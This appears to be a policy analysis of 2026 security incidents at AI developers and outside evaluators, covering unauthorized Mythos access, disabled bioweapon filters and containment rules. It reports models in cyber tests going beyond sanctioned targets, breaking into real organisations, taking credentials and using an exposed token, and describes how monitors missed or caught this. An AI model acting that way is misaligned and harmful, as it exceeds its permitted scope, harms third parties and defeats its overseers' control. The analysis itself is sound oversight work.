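The press had probably already covered this incident. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) adds that the group gained access earlier that month, partly because one member was a contractor for Anthropic. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* reports that Anthropic had no evidence that the incident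 extended beyond a vendor's system.

The model, the month and the involvement of a contractor all match, but the accounts differ on how the group got in. In the risk report, contractors used a flaw to get a key. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the group guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. These could be two steps in one intrusion. The match is likely but not certain, because The Next Web does not connect the cases.

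According to Tom's Hardware, the group learned about Anthropic's naming habits from an earlier breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Hackers allegedly got in through an open-source tool that Mercor used and took about 4 terabytes of data. If this account is right, a weakness in one supplier's software exposed a second supplier's files, which helped outsiders reach a model at a third company. Such files can be useful to an intruder even if they contain no weights, and an evaluator's notes about a developer's systems could help in the same way.

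There is little sign that the group did much harm with Mythos. Tom's Hardware reports that the group asked for simple things such as websites, to avoid attracting attention. Anthropic (2026) found no malicious activity on Mythos in its September threat report, which covers cyber operations from December 2025 to August 2026. Thezvi would worry most about distillation. If three people had each drawn 10 million tokens a day for two weeks, they would have collected 420 million, more than the 300 million estimated for DeepSeek's campaign against Claude. Anthropic reviewed the logs, so it should know whether anything on that scale happened.

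Anthropic's risk report describes another, much longer failure on the same platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run on any of the contractors' traffic. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the records that would have alerted a reviewer. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that a person seeking such a weapon could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

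When Anthropic searched the old conversations, it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. The company's February risk report had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk. This group of lightly vetted outsiders was at least a thousand times larger than METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff. That supports the view that evaluators are a small part of developers' exposure to outsiders, at least for misuse risk.

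### Tests that reached the real internet

In July 2026 Anthropic and AISI each discovered that models being tested had gone beyond the systems they had permission to attack. Anthropic's cases came from an environment run by Irregular, and AISI's came from its own tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The evaluators had reduced the usual cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do.

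Irregular's tests should have had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration gave the models access, which they had been told in their prompts they didn't have. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the worst case, the model took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a harmful software package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 computers. In the third, the model attacked a company's application but stopped after it recognised that the target was real.

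The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic began looking for them only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Rep. Casar's office objected that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its systems would ever have detected the incidents. Neither of the first two affected organisations Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion.

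The same environment also let an OpenAI model onto the internet. According to OpenAI, the made-up target in one test shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked it. One mistake at one evaluator therefore affected two of the largest developers, which fits the Frontier Model Forum's point about the small number of evaluators.

AISI had left its internet connection open so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. It had not clearly told them what else they could do online. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and another developer's models took the rest. Anthropic has confirmed that Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in these tests.

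AISI's runs began on 25 July. On 28 July its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and within about an hour it had stopped the tests and isolated the machines. It told OpenAI on 3 August. Detecting the problem in three days is much better than taking three months, and AISI found it without outside help. But a developer whose secrets were at risk would want to hear within less than six days of the discovery.

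None of these incidents involved model theft. The models ran on the developers' servers and sent commands to the test machines, so the open connection linked the test machines to the internet, not to the weights. Anthropic says its tests ran on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data.

The incidents give some evidence of how well evaluators would protect a copy of a model if they had one. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 22 hours to send. AISI's three days would have been enough to send it three times, and Irregular's three months would have left time to send it slowly enough to avoid suspicion. In AISI's favour, its monitoring reacted to unusual data transfers, which the theft of a large file would also produce. Irregular's mistake is more worrying, because both it and Anthropic believed the environment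 was sealed. A developer that let an evaluator host a model because of that belief would have had no protection.

During AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's model had left exposed online, where a human thief could also have found it. The token didn't lead to anyone's model weights, but an evaluator that tests several companies' models has to make sure that one company's test cannot expose another's credentials.

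### What the developers asked of outside testers

On 4 August OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing. The review would cover how to identify higher-risk tests, agree on their scope, and decide whether to allow internet access or reduced safeguards. OpenAI also wanted clearer expectations about isolation, credential handling, monitoring, when to stop a test, and how quickly to report an incident. It set no specific rules in that announcement.

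Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under new rules, which it published on 31 August. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these rules. By default, a test must run in an isolated environment that can connect only to the model's API, and the evaluator must keep the API keys outside that environment. The evaluator must check this setup before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator must determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds the limits of the test.

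Before the real test, the evaluator should also have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision and without an internet connection. The evaluator should confirm that the exercise can be solved, because a model that cannot reach its target tends to look for another. Prompts should forbid the model from using the internet rather than tell it that there is no connection, since that may be false. During the test, an automated monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if the model breaks the rules.

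These are good rules for containing a model. Their value against theft is mostly incidental, as a comparison with the earlier incidents suggests:

| Incident | Would Anthropic's rules have helped? |
|---|---|
| Irregular's tests | Yes. A check before each evaluation should have found the open connection. |
| AISI's tests | Probably. The models would have had clearer limits, and a live monitor could have stopped them sooner. |
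| METR's stolen API key | No. The key was for public models, which the rules don't cover. |
| Contractors' use of Mythos Preview | No. The contractors were not running cyber tests. |
| LLaMA and Miqu | No. The rules don't mention evaluators that hold weights. |

Keeping API keys outside the test environment protects them from a thief who breaks into it, and blocking outgoing traffic would make large files harder to remove. But the rules don't cover vetting staff, storing transcripts, closing old accounts or securing the evaluator's office network.

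Anthropic guards against weight theft separately, through its own security. From early April it cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These measures follow RAND's advice fairly closely. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". For evaluators that only send queries, this omission mattered more for containment than for the security of the weights, but it would matter for both if evaluators began to host models themselves.

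One of the containment rules could make an evaluator a more attractive target. Monitoring a model's reasoning requires access to it, so more evaluators may end up with raw reasoning, which is more useful to a distiller than ordinary answers. The monitor could run on the developer's side instead, but the developer would then see how the evaluator conducts its tests. If that is unacceptable, the evaluator could run the monitor itself and delete the reasoning once the run has passed its checks, keeping only what it needs to support its findings.
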